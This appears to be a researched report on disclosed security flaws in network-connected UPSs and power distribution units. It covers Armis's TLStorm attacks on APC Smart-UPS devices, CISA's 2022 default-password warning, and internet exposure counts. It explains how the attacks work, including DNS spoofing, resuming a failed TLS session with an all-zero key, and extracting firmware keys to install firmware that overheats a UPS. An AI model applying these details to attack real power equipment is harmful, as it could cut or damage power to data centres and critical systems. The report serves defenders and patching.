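# Disclosed vulnerabilities in network-connected UPS and power distribution units

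## What networked UPSs and power distribution units do, and how they are reached

An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) powers equipment from stored energy, usually batteries, when the mains fails, and most designs also condition the power the rest of the time. A power distribution unit (PDU) divides a power feed among the equipment in a rack. Many UPSs and PDUs now contain small networked computers that let an administrator check a battery or restart a frozen server from another building. These computers can also turn the power off. Since 2022, security researchers have published flaws in such equipment from APC, Dataprobe, Vertiv and ABB. Some of these flaws let an unauthorized person on the network give commands reserved for administrators. There are far fewer publicly known cases of attackers doing this than published flaws.

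How much a flaw matters depends a good deal on the electrical setup, including where the device sits between the grid and the server.

### From the utility feed to the server

IEEE's *Data Center Power* traces the path from the utility's service entrance through transformers, switchgear, UPSs and PDUs to the individual server. In the layout that Texas Instruments describes as dominant since the 1990s, a transformer steps the grid supply down from about 13,000 volts to 480 volts, and the UPS sits on the 480-volt side. If the grid fails, the UPS runs the servers from its batteries until backup generators take over. Power goes from the UPS to the rack, where a PDU splits it among the machines and a power-supply unit converts it to the direct current that the chips use. Racks of AI accelerators get their power in much the same way, with some differences at the rack. Smaller sites often put a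 small UPS in the rack itself to power a few servers.

A UPS can switch off its whole output, cutting power to everything it supplies. That is a few servers for a rack-mounted unit and perhaps a whole room for a large one. Some models also divide their outlets into groups and can switch each group separately. A switched PDU can disconnect a single outlet and leave its neighbours running. Neither device controls the transformers and switchgear upstream.

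Redundancy limits what an attacker can do through one device. Many data centres bring two independent feeds to each rack, an arrangement known as 2N, and plug each server into both. Vertiv's *Considerations for a Highly Available Intelligent Rack Power Distribution Unit*, a white paper from a large maker of UPSs and PDUs, advises operators to set load warnings below half of each PDU's rating, so that either side can carry the full load. To cut power to a server fed this way, an attacker has to switch off both sides, which is easier if both use the same model with the same flaw.

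### UPS designs and the static bypass

*The Different Types of UPS Systems*, a white paper by Spitaels, Zhang and Lin from Schneider Electric (which owns the APC brand), gives typical figures for the three main designs. A kilovolt-ampere (kVA) is a unit of electrical capacity, roughly equal to a kilowatt for modern server loads.

| Design | Typical range | What feeds the load in normal running | Break when the mains fails |
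|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | 0.2–2 kVA | The mains, sometimes through a filter | Under 10 milliseconds |
| Line-interactive | 0.5–5 kVA | The mains, with the voltage corrected | Under 10 milliseconds |
| Double-conversion | 1–1,500 kVA | The UPS's own inverter | None |

The inverter turns direct current from the battery into alternating current for the load. In a standby UPS, it sits idle until the mains fails, when a transfer switch moves the load to it. A line-interactive UPS always keeps its inverter connected to the output and runs it in reverse to charge the battery. It usually also has a transformer with several settings, which raises or lowers a poor mains voltage without drawing on the battery. Most of APC's Smart-UPS range works this way, although Smart-UPS On-Line models are double-conversion machines.

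In a double-conversion UPS a rectifier first turns all the incoming power into direct current, and the inverter then builds fresh alternating current from it. The battery feeds the same inverter. When the mains drops out, no switch has to move and the load sees no gap. Spitaels and colleagues call this the most popular type above 10 kVA, so it is the one that stands behind most large server rooms. (They also describe a newer hybrid, for small dense installations, which merges rectifier and inverter into one converter.)

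Double-conversion machines generally also have a static bypass, an electronic switch that connects the input to the output, around the rectifier and inverter. According to the Electrical Installation Guide's *Types of static UPSs*, the UPS can move its load to the bypass without interruption if one of its own parts fails, or if the load draws more current than the inverter can supply. On bypass, a disturbance on the input can pass straight through to the servers. Some operators normally run on the bypass because it wastes less energy; the inverter then stays in reserve, and the changeover takes up to about 10 milliseconds instead of none. A maintenance bypass is a separate line that a technician closes by hand.

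The static bypass is relevant to security because software can operate it. Schneider Electric's *UPS Network Management Card 3 User Guide* (2024) lists remote commands that switch certain UPS models into and out of bypass, so that staff can service the unit without turning off the load. Someone who misused the command would leave every server running but remove some or all of the room's power protection. Staff would notice little until the next mains fault unless they saw the UPS's own status display or alarms.

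### The network card and the controller behind it

Many UPSs ship without a network connection. *Attacking UPS Network Cards to Take Down Data Centers*, by the industrial cybersecurity company Claroty, explains that buyers usually add one by purchasing a network management card, a small computer that slots into the UPS. Other models have the card built in.

The everyday use of a networked UPS is monitoring. Schneider Electric's network card displays the input voltage, the load, the battery charge and how many minutes the battery could power the current load. It also sends alarms by e-mail or to a central logging system.

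The less obvious reason is orderly shutdown. A battery lasts a limited time, and if the generator does not start, the servers should close their files and stop before the power goes. Software on each server, which Schneider Electric sells as PowerChute Network Shutdown, waits for a warning from the card and then shuts the machine down properly. Claroty notes that some makers also connect their UPSs to virtualisation platforms such as VMware vSphere, so that virtual machines shut down properly too. Once the servers are down, it makes sense for the card to cut the UPS's output to save the remaining battery charge, and to restore output when mains power returns. The ability to switch off the load is therefore an intended part of the design. Schneider Electric's card also offers a version of the command with no shutdown delay.

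The card's computer is separate from the controller that runs the power electronics. Claroty's researchers showed this with a second-hand Vertiv card. They worked out which pins carried its supply and fed it 10 volts from a bench unit, and the card started its own Linux operating system and served its web page with no UPS attached. They estimated from a sister product's data sheet that the card draws at most about 3.6 watts. Schneider Electric's guide also suggests this separation, since it says that pressing the reset button on its card restarts the management interface without affecting the UPS's output power.

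This separation limits what an attacker can do through a flaw in the card. Someone who takes over the card can send the UPS any command the card can normally send, including "output off". The controller's own firmware governs how the inverter forms its voltage and the limits that protect the battery and circuits, so an attacker would have to replace that firmware to change them. The card may offer a way to try this, since Schneider Electric's guide includes instructions for updating the UPS's firmware through the card. Whether altered firmware would run depends on whether the UPS checks for a valid signature from the maker. An attacker therefore needs only control of the card, or a password to it, to cut the power, but a claim that they could damage the UPS or the equipment it powers needs much more evidence.

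### Metered and switched PDUs

Eaton's *PDU Product Families* distinguishes basic PDUs, which are plain strips of outlets, from metered units that show their load on a local display, monitored units that report it over the network, and switched units that also let an administrator control the outlets remotely. Makers use these names differently. Raritan, for example, uses "metered" for PDUs that report over the network and "monitored" for ones that only have a display. The important difference for this report is whether software can switch the outlets on and off. If it can't, an intruder in a networked PDU might read or falsify its measurements, or attack other machines from it, but could not use it to turn off a server.

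The switches are relays, which are mechanical contacts that an electrical signal opens or closes. Operators use them to cut and restore power to a server that has stopped responding, which is often the quickest way to fix it. They also switch outlets on one after another to stagger the surges of current that servers' power supplies draw when connected. Vertiv puts each surge at more than 50 amps for a few tens of microseconds.

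Vertiv's paper describes three kinds of relay, which behave differently when the PDU's own electronics fail. A normally-open relay needs constant power to keep its outlet on, so the server goes down if the relay supply fails. A normally-closed relay needs power only to turn its outlet off, so the outlet stays on. A bistable relay needs power only to change position, and according to Vertiv it also keeps its outlet on if the relay supply fails. Two PDUs with the same software and the same bug could therefore respond differently to a fault that disabled their electronics.

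At least one product, Dataprobe's iBoot-PDU, has less separation between network and power than a typical UPS. Claroty found that the Linux computer that serves the device's web page also sends the signals that open and close the relays. Because there is no second controller in between, anyone who can run their own program on that computer can control the outlets.

### Four routes to a device

Besides serving web pages, this equipment supports some older protocols for communicating with other machines. SNMP (Simple Network Management Protocol) lets software read values from a device, change its settings and receive its alerts. Modbus, an industrial protocol, lets a control system read and write numbered values in a device, and its ordinary form has no login.

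A management interface is most exposed when it is open to the internet. An owner who wants to reach a PDU at a remote site can give it a public address, but then anyone who finds that address can open the login page. If the login has a flaw, nothing else blocks an attacker. Claroty reported that owners commonly exposed the iBoot-PDU's web server this way.

Makers offer cloud services partly so that administrators can reach a device without giving it a public address. The device opens an outgoing connection to the maker's servers, which firewalls normally allow, and keeps it open. The administrator logs in to the service, and commands travel back over the same connection. Schneider Electric describes its EcoStruxure IT product as cloud-based monitoring, whereas Dataprobe's service can switch outlets directly and open the PDU's own management page. With a service like Dataprobe's, the maker's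 access checks, rather than the owner's firewall, determine who can reach the device.

Most UPSs and PDUs can't be reached by either of these routes, so an attacker has to come through the internal network, perhaps starting from an office computer infected through an email attachment. If nothing separates that computer from the power equipment, the attacker can reach every service the card offers. Schneider Electric's card supports web access, two kinds of command line, file transfer, SNMP, Modbus and BACnet, a protocol for building systems. By default, the current version enables encrypted web access, disables unencrypted web access and requires a new password at the first login. These are good defaults, but they don't protect against a flaw in the login code.

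The last way to reach these devices is through management software on a server. Large sites use a central program, such as Schneider Electric's Data Center Expert, to monitor hundreds of cards instead of logging in to each one. If the program can also send commands, an intruder who takes over the server gains the access it uses to send them. This can happen even if the UPSs and PDUs have no flaws, so a list of their known vulnerabilities would not reveal the risk.

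### How a flaw becomes a CVE, and what its score omits

Researchers who find a flaw in these products usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately, allow time for a fix, and publish once it is available. During this process an authorised body, often the maker or the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), gives the flaw a CVE identifier, a public reference number that begins with the year. The maker, CISA or both then issue an advisory that names the affected versions, describes the flaw in general terms and tells owners what to install, since the flaw remains until they do. For the iBoot-PDU, Dataprobe released corrected firmware, and CISA's industrial-control team published an advisory alongside Claroty's account.

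The advisory normally carries a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. In version 3 of the system, which Claroty used for both the Dataprobe and the Vertiv flaws, the base score has two parts. One reflects how easy the flaw is to exploit, based on whether it works over a network and whether it needs special conditions, a login or some action by a user. The other reflects how badly it compromises the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system. A flaw that anyone on the network can exploit without a password, and that fully compromises the device, scores 3.9 for ease and 5.9 for impact, for a total of 9.8 after rounding. The same flaw would score 8.8 if it needed an ordinary user's login.

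The severity score does not account for what equipment depends on the device. The worst iBoot-PDU flaws and the Vertiv card flaws all scored 9.8, though the iBoot-PDU switches the outlets in a single rack and the Vertiv card may manage a UPS the size of a wardrobe. The scoring system lets owners adjust a score for their own circumstances, but the published score does not include that adjustment.

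A score also rates each flaw separately, even though attackers combine them. Claroty scored the weakness in Dataprobe's cloud service at 8.6, lower than the two worst flaws in the PDU itself. But the cloud weakness made those two flaws reachable on devices behind a firewall.

The score also doesn't measure how likely an attack is. A flaw gets the same basic score whether researchers have demonstrated it on one second-hand card or criminals use it every day. Evidence of actual use has to come from other sources, such as CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. A flaw's absence from that catalogue is weaker evidence than its presence, because many owners of UPS cards keep no logs that would reveal an intruder.

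## TLStorm: three flaws in APC Smart-UPS devices (2022)

On 8 March 2022, the security company Armis (2022) announced three vulnerabilities, collectively named TLStorm, in APC's Smart-UPS range. Two let an attacker posing as Schneider Electric's cloud service run code on the UPS. The third, a weakness in how the UPS checked new firmware, affected many models with no cloud connection. Armis's researchers replaced the firmware that controls a UPS's power electronics and then made the UPS overheat until it smoked. This went beyond what an intruder who controls only a network card can do with ordinary commands.

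### SmartConnect and the TLS connection

The two cloud flaws affect models with the SmartConnect feature. According to *TLStorm*, Armis' main account of the research, these models have a dedicated Ethernet port that connects the UPS to Schneider Electric's cloud. The owner can then use a web portal to manage the UPS remotely and install new firmware. The UPS connects automatically when it starts up and reconnects whenever it loses contact.

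Because the cloud can send new firmware, the UPS has to check that the server it connects to belongs to Schneider Electric. TLS does this through a handshake at the start of the connection. The server presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. The UPS and the server also agree on a shared secret key, which they use to encrypt everything that follows and to detect tampering.

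A full handshake takes time and computing power, so TLS offers a shortcut called session resumption. After a successful handshake, both computers store the secret key with a session identifier. When they reconnect, they can refer to the identifier, reuse the key and skip the certificate check. This is normally safe because only the genuine server would have the key.

### An empty key (CVE-2022-22806)

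APC used NanoSSL, a commercial TLS library made by Mocana. Sarel and Levy (2022) explain in their Black Hat Asia slides, *A set of critical vulnerabilities in Smart-UPS devices*, that the library saved the session identifier during the handshake but generated the secret key only after the handshake had succeeded. If the handshake failed partway, the library left the identifier in place. The UPS then held a record of a session that had never been established, with an identifier and an all-zero key.

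An attacker posing as the cloud server could therefore let one handshake fail and then resume the session left over from it. The UPS would use the stored key, which the attacker knew because it was all zeros, so the connection would succeed without a valid certificate. The UPS would then treat the attacker's machine as Schneider Electric's server and accept a firmware upgrade from it.

The failed handshake should have ended the connection. According to Armis, the library's manual instructs developers to close a connection after any TLS error, but APC's code ignored some errors and kept using the connection. Armis therefore calls APC's error handling the root cause. The library is also partly at fault, since it left a half-finished session accessible to later code. Two months after the first announcement, Armis reported five more vulnerabilities with the same origin in network switches from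 Aruba and Avaya. Since all three manufacturers misused the library in the same way, it is probably too easy to misuse.

Schneider Electric's advisory classifies this flaw under the standard category "authentication bypass by capture-replay". The label is a little misleading, because in the attack that Armis describes, the attacker creates the faulty session and doesn't need to record a genuine connection and play it back.

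### An overflow while reassembling packets (CVE-2022-22805)

APC's habit of ignoring errors also caused the second TLS flaw. TLS sends data in units called records, and a sender may split a record into several fragments. The receiving program sets aside memory and copies the fragments into it until the record is complete. If it copies in more data than the memory can hold, the surplus overwrites whatever is stored next to it. This is a buffer overflow, and an attacker who controls the surplus can sometimes use it to take over the program.

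In the Smart-UPS, the overflow could happen if APC's code left the connection open after the library reported an error. The library was not designed to keep working in that state. The UPS had not checked the server's identity when the overflow occurred, so the attacker needed no credentials.

Armis says the overflow can lead to remote code execution. Sarel and Levy devote much more of their slides to the empty key, which looks easier to exploit because an attacker only has to send an ordinary firmware upgrade, rather than work out how to turn corrupted memory into a running program.

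### Why encryption could not replace a signature (CVE-2022-0715)

Because of the third flaw, Smart-UPS devices would run an attacker's firmware file. Without that flaw, an attacker would have gained little by getting a device to accept a firmware upgrade.

APC encrypted its firmware files with a symmetric key, which both encrypts and decrypts data. Every UPS contained the key because it had to decrypt a file before installing it. Armis found that all units of the same model shared one key and that someone with physical access to a UPS could extract it. That person could then write new firmware, encrypt it with that key and install it on any other UPS of that model.

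Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the firmware, which protects the maker's designs and makes bugs harder to look for, but it is a poor way to verify who wrote a file. A file encrypted by someone who had extracted the key would decrypt as correctly as one from APC, and the UPS had no other way to check where a file came from.

A digital signature solves this with two keys. The maker signs each file with a private key that never leaves its own systems, and the device checks the signature with a public key. Someone who takes the device apart can copy the public key but can't use it to sign files. The firmware in many products is both encrypted and signed, but APC had only encrypted its firmware.

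Schneider Electric's advisory says the flaw matters "if a key is leaked", but Armis did not need a leak from inside the company. Its researchers started with a firmware file from the manufacturer's own update program, but the contents looked like random data and they could not guess the key. The processor also blocked them from reading the firmware stored inside it. They then took a related Smart-UPS without SmartConnect and read decrypted firmware from its working memory, a small piece at a time. They built a small rig to automate the work, which comes to 100 hours for about 1,200 pieces at around five minutes each. This method is slow and needs physical access to a UPS, but an attacker would only have to use it once for each key.

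How an attacker would deliver the altered file depends on the model. SmartConnect models can receive firmware from the cloud. Armis says older models with a network management card can receive it over the local network, and most models also accept it from a USB drive. Armis also advises changing the card's default password, which implies that an intruder on the local network would normally have to get past the card's login. Schneider Electric scores the flaw at 8.9 for connected devices and 6.9 for unconnected ones, which an attacker has to reach in person.

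### What "from the internet" requires

The two TLS flaws are in the connection that the UPS itself makes to the cloud, so an attacker has to answer in place of the cloud server to exploit them. Armis's statement that attackers could take over devices "via the Internet without any user interaction" is true, but it could easily be read to mean that an attacker can connect to any UPS in the world. TechTarget's *Researchers uncover vulnerabilities in APC Smart-UPS devices* made roughly that mistake when it attributed the exposure to a web-based administration portal.

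Sarel and Levy's slides show one way to do this, known as DNS spoofing. Before the UPS can contact the cloud, it has to look up the cloud's numerical address in the internet's directory system, DNS (Domain Name System). In the attack, it receives a false address and connects to the attacker's server instead.

The attacker must therefore be able to interfere with either the DNS answer or the connection itself. Help Net Security's *Widely used UPS devices can be hijacked and destroyed remotely* gives two examples: an intruder already on the internal network can intercept the UPS's traffic, and an outside attacker can try to poison the DNS records that the victim's network relies on. Someone who controls the site's router, or equipment at its internet provider, would also be well placed to interfere. The attacker has to be ready when the UPS opens a connection, which happens at start-up and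 after any interruption.

TLS exists largely to defend against people in these positions. An attacker who redirects a connection normally gets no further because they can't produce a valid certificate, but with the empty key they didn't need one.

Schneider Electric's advisory on TLStorm, *SEVD-2022-067-02* (2022), gives each TLS flaw a score of 9.0 and rates its "attack complexity" as high, meaning that an attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. With low complexity and everything else unchanged, the score would have been 10.

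In practice, I would expect this to make TLStorm more useful against a chosen target than against thousands of strangers at once.

An outsider would have to tamper with each victim's DNS answers or traffic, unless they corrupted a DNS server that many victims share. The victim's firewall gives less protection than it would against a direct connection, because it normally lets the UPS make outbound connections. Armis recommends rules that allow the UPS to contact only a few management machines and Schneider Electric's cloud. If those rules specify the cloud's real addresses, they would block connections misdirected by false DNS answers, but they would not stop someone who intercepts traffic on its way to the real address.

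### What Armis did to the UPS

When a Smart-UPS runs on battery, its inverter uses four electronic switches, arranged as an H-bridge, to connect the battery to a transformer, first in one direction and then in the other. The transformer raises the resulting alternating current to mains voltage. The firmware controls the timing of the switches, so Sarel and Levy could control that timing by replacing the firmware.

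The researchers first considered a short circuit, in which the switches would connect the battery directly to ground. The slides mark this as "hardware protected", meaning that the circuit prevented the fault whatever the firmware did. They then tried an open circuit, which suddenly interrupts the current through the transformer, and the hardware did not prevent it.

An open circuit sounds harmless, but a transformer's winding resists any sudden change in its current. When the path is broken, the voltage across the winding jumps. In the Smart-UPS the jump also reached the battery side of the circuit, where a capacitor normally smooths the voltage. Sarel and Levy give the capacitor's size as 2,700 microfarads and the jump as 33 volts in about one microsecond. The current into a capacitor is its capacitance multiplied by the rate at which its voltage changes:

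$$I = C\,\frac{\Delta V}{\Delta t} = \frac{0.0027 \times 33}{0.000001} \approx 89{,}000 \text{ amps}$$

The slides round this up to about 100,000 amps. The real current was almost certainly far smaller, because the formula ignores the resistance and inductance of real capacitors and wiring. With a resistance of 10 milliohms, which would be low for a capacitor of this kind, 33 volts could drive no more than 3,300 amps. Inductance limits how fast a current can rise. With 20 nanohenries, also a modest figure, the current could reach only about 1,650 amps in a microsecond. Much of the 33 volts probably appeared across this resistance and inductance, and so did not charge the capacitor.

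The better evidence is Armis's report that its researchers damaged a UPS over the network and made it "literally go up in smoke". SC Media's *Patched vulnerability in widely used UPS devices* describes a video in which the researchers used modified firmware to turn the power on and off, change the output voltage and waveform, and overheat the UPS until it gave off smoke. Armis compared this to the television series *Mr. Robot*, in which an APC UPS explodes. The demonstration produced only smoke from one UPS in a laboratory, but it does show that firmware could exploit a gap in the hardware protections.

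Armis also said, on weaker evidence, that an attacker could damage the equipment plugged into the UPS. Its head of research, Barak Hadad, told SC Media that an output shaped like a square wave, instead of the smooth wave of the mains, could "slowly make devices break or behave in a weird way". The video showed a changed waveform. Armis did not report destroying a server this way, and many power supplies tolerate imperfect waveforms, so the claim remains an inference.

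The result is also specific to the circuit the researchers studied. Another UPS might have a different capacitor, a different arrangement of switches, or hardware that also blocks the open circuit. The much larger UPSs that supply AI halls would need their own tests.

Armis also raised the possibility that an attacker might leave the UPS undamaged and use it as a base for attacks on other machines. A UPS often shares an internal network with the equipment it powers, and few owners would think to look for an intruder there, so altered firmware could survive on it for a long time. This is plausible for any networked device that runs an attacker's code, but Armis presented it as a risk and did not claim to have seen it happen.

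### The numbers in the headlines

The headline of Armis's press release included the phrase "Exposing More than 20 Million Enterprise Devices", but the text below it gives the same figure as the number of UPSs that APC has sold worldwide. That total doesn't measure how many are still in use, how many have SmartConnect or how many ran affected firmware.

Armis also said that almost eight in ten companies were exposed, according to its own data. A firm with one affected UPS counts the same in this figure as a firm with a thousand. Armis sells software that finds and monitors devices on company networks, and the companies it can see may not be typical. Hadad told SC Media that "over 50%" of Armis's clients used the devices, but the two figures may measure different things. Both suggest that Smart-UPS devices are very common in large organisations, but neither is a count of vulnerable devices.

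### Schneider Electric's fixes

Armis reported the flaws to Schneider Electric on 31 October 2021 and published them a little over four months later. Patches existed for only some models at that point, although Armis said a patch was generally available. According to the advisory's revision history, only some SmartConnect models had fixes in late March 2022. The SmartConnect versions of the SMTL, SCL and SMX series received fixes in May, and models without SmartConnect received them between June and November.

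The list of affected products grew during the same period. Armis's original table listed five series without SmartConnect, and the current advisory lists ten. Schneider Electric added the SURTD series in June and removed it in November after finding that CVE-2022-0715 did not affect it. Schneider Electric's *Security Notification* (2022), the download page for the advisory, lists version 7.0, from November 2022, as the latest revision.

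Schneider Electric gives each Smart-UPS an ID number that determines which firmware the device needs, so two devices from the same series may need different versions.

| Series | Affected firmware | First version with a fix | Flaws addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT with SmartConnect (ID 1015) | 04.5 and earlier | 04.6 | Both TLS flaws; firmware flaw in part |
| SMC with SmartConnect (ID 1018) | 04.2 and earlier | 04.3 | Both TLS flaws; firmware flaw in part |
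| SMTL, SCL and SMX with SmartConnect | 14.9 and earlier | 15.0 | Both TLS flaws; firmware flaw in part |
| SMT, SMC and SMX without SmartConnect | 14.9 and earlier | 15.0 | Firmware flaw in part |
| SCL without SmartConnect | 14.9 and earlier | 15.1 | Firmware flaw in part |
| SRT, SRTL and CSH2 | 14.9 and earlier | 15.0 | Firmware flaw in part |
| SRC | 13.9 and earlier | 15.0 | Firmware flaw in part |
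| XU | 00.3, 02.6 or 14.9 and earlier, depending on the ID | 15.0 | Firmware flaw in part |
| XP | 02.3 and earlier | 15.0 | Firmware flaw in part |
| Some discontinued SMT, SMC, SMX and SRC models | All | None | None |

For the discontinued models, Schneider Electric recommends buying a replacement.

The advisory lists every fix for CVE-2022-0715 as a "partial remediation". The release notes for one group of models, *Smart-UPS SCL with SmartConnect Series Firmware Release Notes* (2024), help explain why. Version 15.1 made it harder to extract the firmware from a UPS and to gain access to it over the network. That would slow anyone who tried to repeat Armis's work, but the UPS still had no signature to check. Version 15.5, which Schneider Electric released on 13 November 2023, added firmware signing and replaced SmartConnect's TLS library with MbedTLS. The underlying flaw therefore lasted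 about 20 months in these models after Armis made it public.

Once an owner installed one of the partial fixes, the UPS no longer accepted firmware through its network management card. This was inconvenient for anyone maintaining many UPSs, but it closed the route that an intruder on the local network could have used. Schneider Electric promised to restore the feature in a later update, and has done so on at least some models that now check signatures.

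Other models still lack signing. Schneider Electric's support page *How do I update the firmware of my CSH, SCL, SMC, SMT* lists 54 firmware entries and marks 37 as cryptographically signed and 17 as unsigned. The signed entries include all the SmartConnect models in the advisory, so installing the current firmware on those models closes the route through the cloud and adds the signature check. The unsigned entries include several older SMT, SMC, SMX and SRT models. An attacker would need a route other than the cloud to deliver firmware to those, such as a cable.

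The same table shows that 33 of the 54 entries cannot be updated with the output on, so the owner has to shut down the connected equipment or move it to another supply. Schneider Electric's *How to Upgrade Firmware on Smart-UPS Models Using the Firmware Upgrade Wizard* warns that the UPS provides no battery backup during an upgrade, which may take 25 to 30 minutes. Hadad told Help Net Security that Schneider Electric could not push the fix to every connected UPS because of this downtime. Customers had to choose to install it, and some will not have done so.

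### Whether anyone has used the flaws

When Armis announced TLStorm, it said that neither it nor Schneider Electric knew of any exploitation. Six days later, the state agency Mississippi ITS issued an alert, *Multiple Vulnerabilities in Schneider Electric APC Smart UPS* (2022), which also said there were no reports of attacks. No attack has been publicly reported since. OpenCVE's database entry *CVE-2022-0715* (2022) marks the firmware flaw as absent from CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. Armis cites the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid as a precedent for tampering with UPSs, but that attack is not evidence that anyone has used TLStorm.

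It is hard to know how much weight to give this silence. Armis said that an attack could succeed without any "signs of attack", but Hadad told SC Media that a malicious firmware upgrade would involve "a lot of data" and that the abnormal traffic would be obvious to anyone looking for it. Both can be true if hardly anyone is looking, and Hadad said that companies often leave their UPSs out of security monitoring. The firmware that Sarel and Levy extracted was only about 150 kilobytes. A transfer of that size might stand out against a UPS's usual traffic but would be easy to miss on a busy company network.

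## The 2022 US government warning and the number of exposed devices

On 29 March 2022, three weeks after Armis announced TLStorm, CISA and the US Department of Energy warned in CISA's *Mitigating Attacks Against Uninterruptible Power Supply Devices* (2022) that they were "aware of threat actors gaining access to a variety of internet-connected" UPSs. The attackers often used a much simpler method than TLStorm, logging in with the username and password set at the factory. Armis had demonstrated its attacks in a laboratory, whereas the agencies were reporting intrusions that had already happened. The agencies gave almost no details, and the published counts of exposed devices supply only some of the missing information.

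### Why default passwords work

A new network card needs a username and password so that the installer can log in for the first time. Ellen Boehm of the security company Keyfactor said in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues UPS Warning* that the owner should replace these credentials after installation.

Default passwords protect very little if nobody replaces them. A 2013 alert on CISA's website describes the general problem. Makers print default passwords in their manuals, and other people collect them into lists. Search engines such as Shodan index equipment that responds to internet connections, and anyone with a fast connection can scan every address in IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems. Someone who finds a UPS's login page can look up the default password for that model and try it. A default login usually has administrator rights, which on many UPS cards include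 switching off the output.

This method doesn't depend on a programming error, so a fully patched card is still vulnerable to it. Schneider Electric's current card requires a new password at the first login, but that doesn't change the passwords on cards that owners installed years ago.

Two months before the warning, the threat-intelligence company Cyble had been able to get into APC Smart-UPS devices on the internet that still had their factory passwords, according to CRN's *Over 20,000 Data Center Apps At Risk Of Attack*. Cyble's *Data Centers facing The risk of cyberattacks* (2022) examined the software that operators use to run data centres, including the parts that manage UPSs and PDUs. According to DatacenterDynamics' *More than 20,000 data center management and monitoring applications exposed online*, Cyble's researchers could, among other things, control the UPS, change load and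 voltage settings, and delete logs in the exposed systems. Cyble did not catch anyone else using this access, but an intruder who can delete logs can remove much of the evidence of an intrusion, which makes it harder to find out how often intrusions happen.

### What the agencies told owners to do

CISA and the Energy Department put one instruction above the rest, which was to take UPS management interfaces off the internet immediately. Their full list of protective measures was short:

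- Find every UPS and similar system, and make sure that nobody can reach it from the internet.
- If a management interface has to be reachable from the internet, which the agencies expected to be rare, put it behind a virtual private network (VPN), require multifactor authentication and use long, strong passwords.
- Check whether each UPS still has its factory username and password, and change them if so.
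- Apply the same rules on password length to all UPSs and similar systems, and turn on features that time out or lock the login.

A VPN requires users to log in to the internal network before they can open the UPS's own login page. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The VPN can enforce multifactor authentication even if the UPS card doesn't support it, so the two measures work well together on old equipment.

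Taking the interface off the internet stops outsiders from trying passwords on it directly, even if the default password is still in place. It doesn't stop an intruder who is already on the internal network, but changing the default password helps against that. An owner who only takes the interface off the internet still relies on every other machine in the building being secure.

The agencies also noted that responsibility for an organisation's UPSs may fall to IT staff, building operations, industrial maintenance or outside companies that monitor equipment under contract. This is a likely reason why default passwords survive. An electrician who installs a UPS may regard the job as finished once the batteries charge, while the IT department may never learn that the new unit has a web page. A monitoring contractor who needs remote access may have made the unit reachable from the internet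 without telling either of them. Finding all the UPSs in such an organisation could take longer than securing them.

On 27 April the agencies issued a revised version with the same warning and measures. The main addition was a footnote on industrial uses of UPSs, including railway signalling and train control, heart monitors, ships' rudder systems, traffic lights, electrical substations and water pumps. Losing a UPS in these systems could be dangerous, but the agencies did not say that attackers had reached any of them.

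### What the agencies left out

The notice does not name any victims, attackers or products, give the number of cases, or describe any effects. The phrase "a variety of" devices suggests more than one model. The word "often" implies that some intruders got in without a default password, but the agencies did not describe any other method.

The notice's most important omission is what happened after attackers gained access. "Gaining access" could mean that someone looked at a battery reading and left, used the card to explore the rest of the network, or turned off the power. The word "attacks" in the title doesn't specify which. Government agencies have good reasons to protect victims' identities and their own sources, so the omission isn't evidence that nothing happened. However, the notice doesn't prove that attackers have shut down equipment through a UPS.

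The agencies described people logging in with known passwords. They did not mention TLStorm or recommend firmware updates, so the warning is not evidence that anyone used TLStorm, even though it came soon after those flaws were disclosed. The remedies also barely overlap. Hiding the login page and changing the password would not fix TLStorm's two cloud flaws, because they affect a connection that the UPS itself opens. An owner who installed Schneider Electric's patches but kept the default password would still be exposed to the logins the agencies described.

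In the Control Global blog post *CISA finally issues guidance on cyber issues with Uninterruptible Power Supplies (UPSs)*, a specialist in industrial control systems welcomed the notice but complained that it left out PDUs and the insecure protocols that UPSs use. The complaint about protocols is fair, since a strong password on the web page doesn't protect a protocol that doesn't require one. The complaint about PDUs is only partly right. The agencies never named them, but they told owners to find "UPSs and similar systems", and a switched PDU is a fairly obvious example.

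More recent attacks on other facility equipment make it more plausible that some intruders would cause damage rather than just look around. The Hacker News' *U.S. Agencies Warn Refrigeration Controller Attacks Could Cause Fires and Inventory Losses* (2026) reported that in October and November 2026, attackers used internet-accessible refrigeration controllers to heat supermarket units across Europe, in some cases to 50 °C, and spoiled the food inside. US agencies responded on 5 November with a warning that repeated much of the advice they gave UPS owners in 2022, according to Coker's *CISA, FBI Urge Action to Protect Industrial Refrigeration Networks* (2026).

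### Counting devices on the open internet

Censys' *Exposed Outlets*, the best-known count of exposed power-switching equipment, predates the notice and reports 2,617 networked power switches at public IPv4 addresses. Censys continually scans the internet and sells access to the results, so it could search its records of each address's responses.

Recognising the right devices was difficult. Censys first searched a retail website for power products with remote control, then downloaded several makers' firmware and manuals to look for identifying details. The most useful detail was the security certificate that a maker installs on its devices at the factory. Some devices also showed their name in the login prompt or their exact version in a web page title.

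In many cases, only a simple login form prevented strangers from controlling the power, and a few devices lacked even that. Censys found 73 open ports (numbered points at which a device accepts connections) on one maker's products, and 50 of them gave anyone who connected a command line for managing the device.

Censys thought that most of the exposure was accidental. At most of these addresses, it detected a different operating system from the one it expected the power switch to run, which suggests that a router or similar machine was passing connections through to a device behind it. One possible cause is UPnP, a feature that lets a device open a path from the internet through the router without involving the owner.

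Claroty's *Jumping NAT to Shut Down Electric Devices* dates the Censys study to July 2021 and adds that about 31% of the devices were made by Dataprobe, which would be roughly 800. That share excludes devices that connected only through Dataprobe's cloud service. The result led Claroty to investigate Dataprobe's iBoot-PDU, where it found serious flaws.

The figure of 2,617 is a poor guide to how many data centres are at risk. It is probably too low as a count of all such devices, because Censys's search terms, which it called "rudimentary", would miss makers it hadn't looked up and many devices whose owners had replaced the factory certificate. But it also includes small consumer products that may control only minor loads, such as a lamp. The figure covers only power switches, so it doesn't measure how many UPSs were open to the kind of intrusion CISA described.

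Cyble's January 2022 study did include UPS products, and it found a much larger total of over 20,000 exposed instances of data-centre management software. eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Data Center Management Apps Exposed to Internet* reports that APC products made up more than half. This total isn't a count of UPSs either, because one instance might manage a whole site and the total also covers software for cooling systems and equipment tracking. Cyble reported "several" instances with default passwords, which is too vague to turn into a rate.

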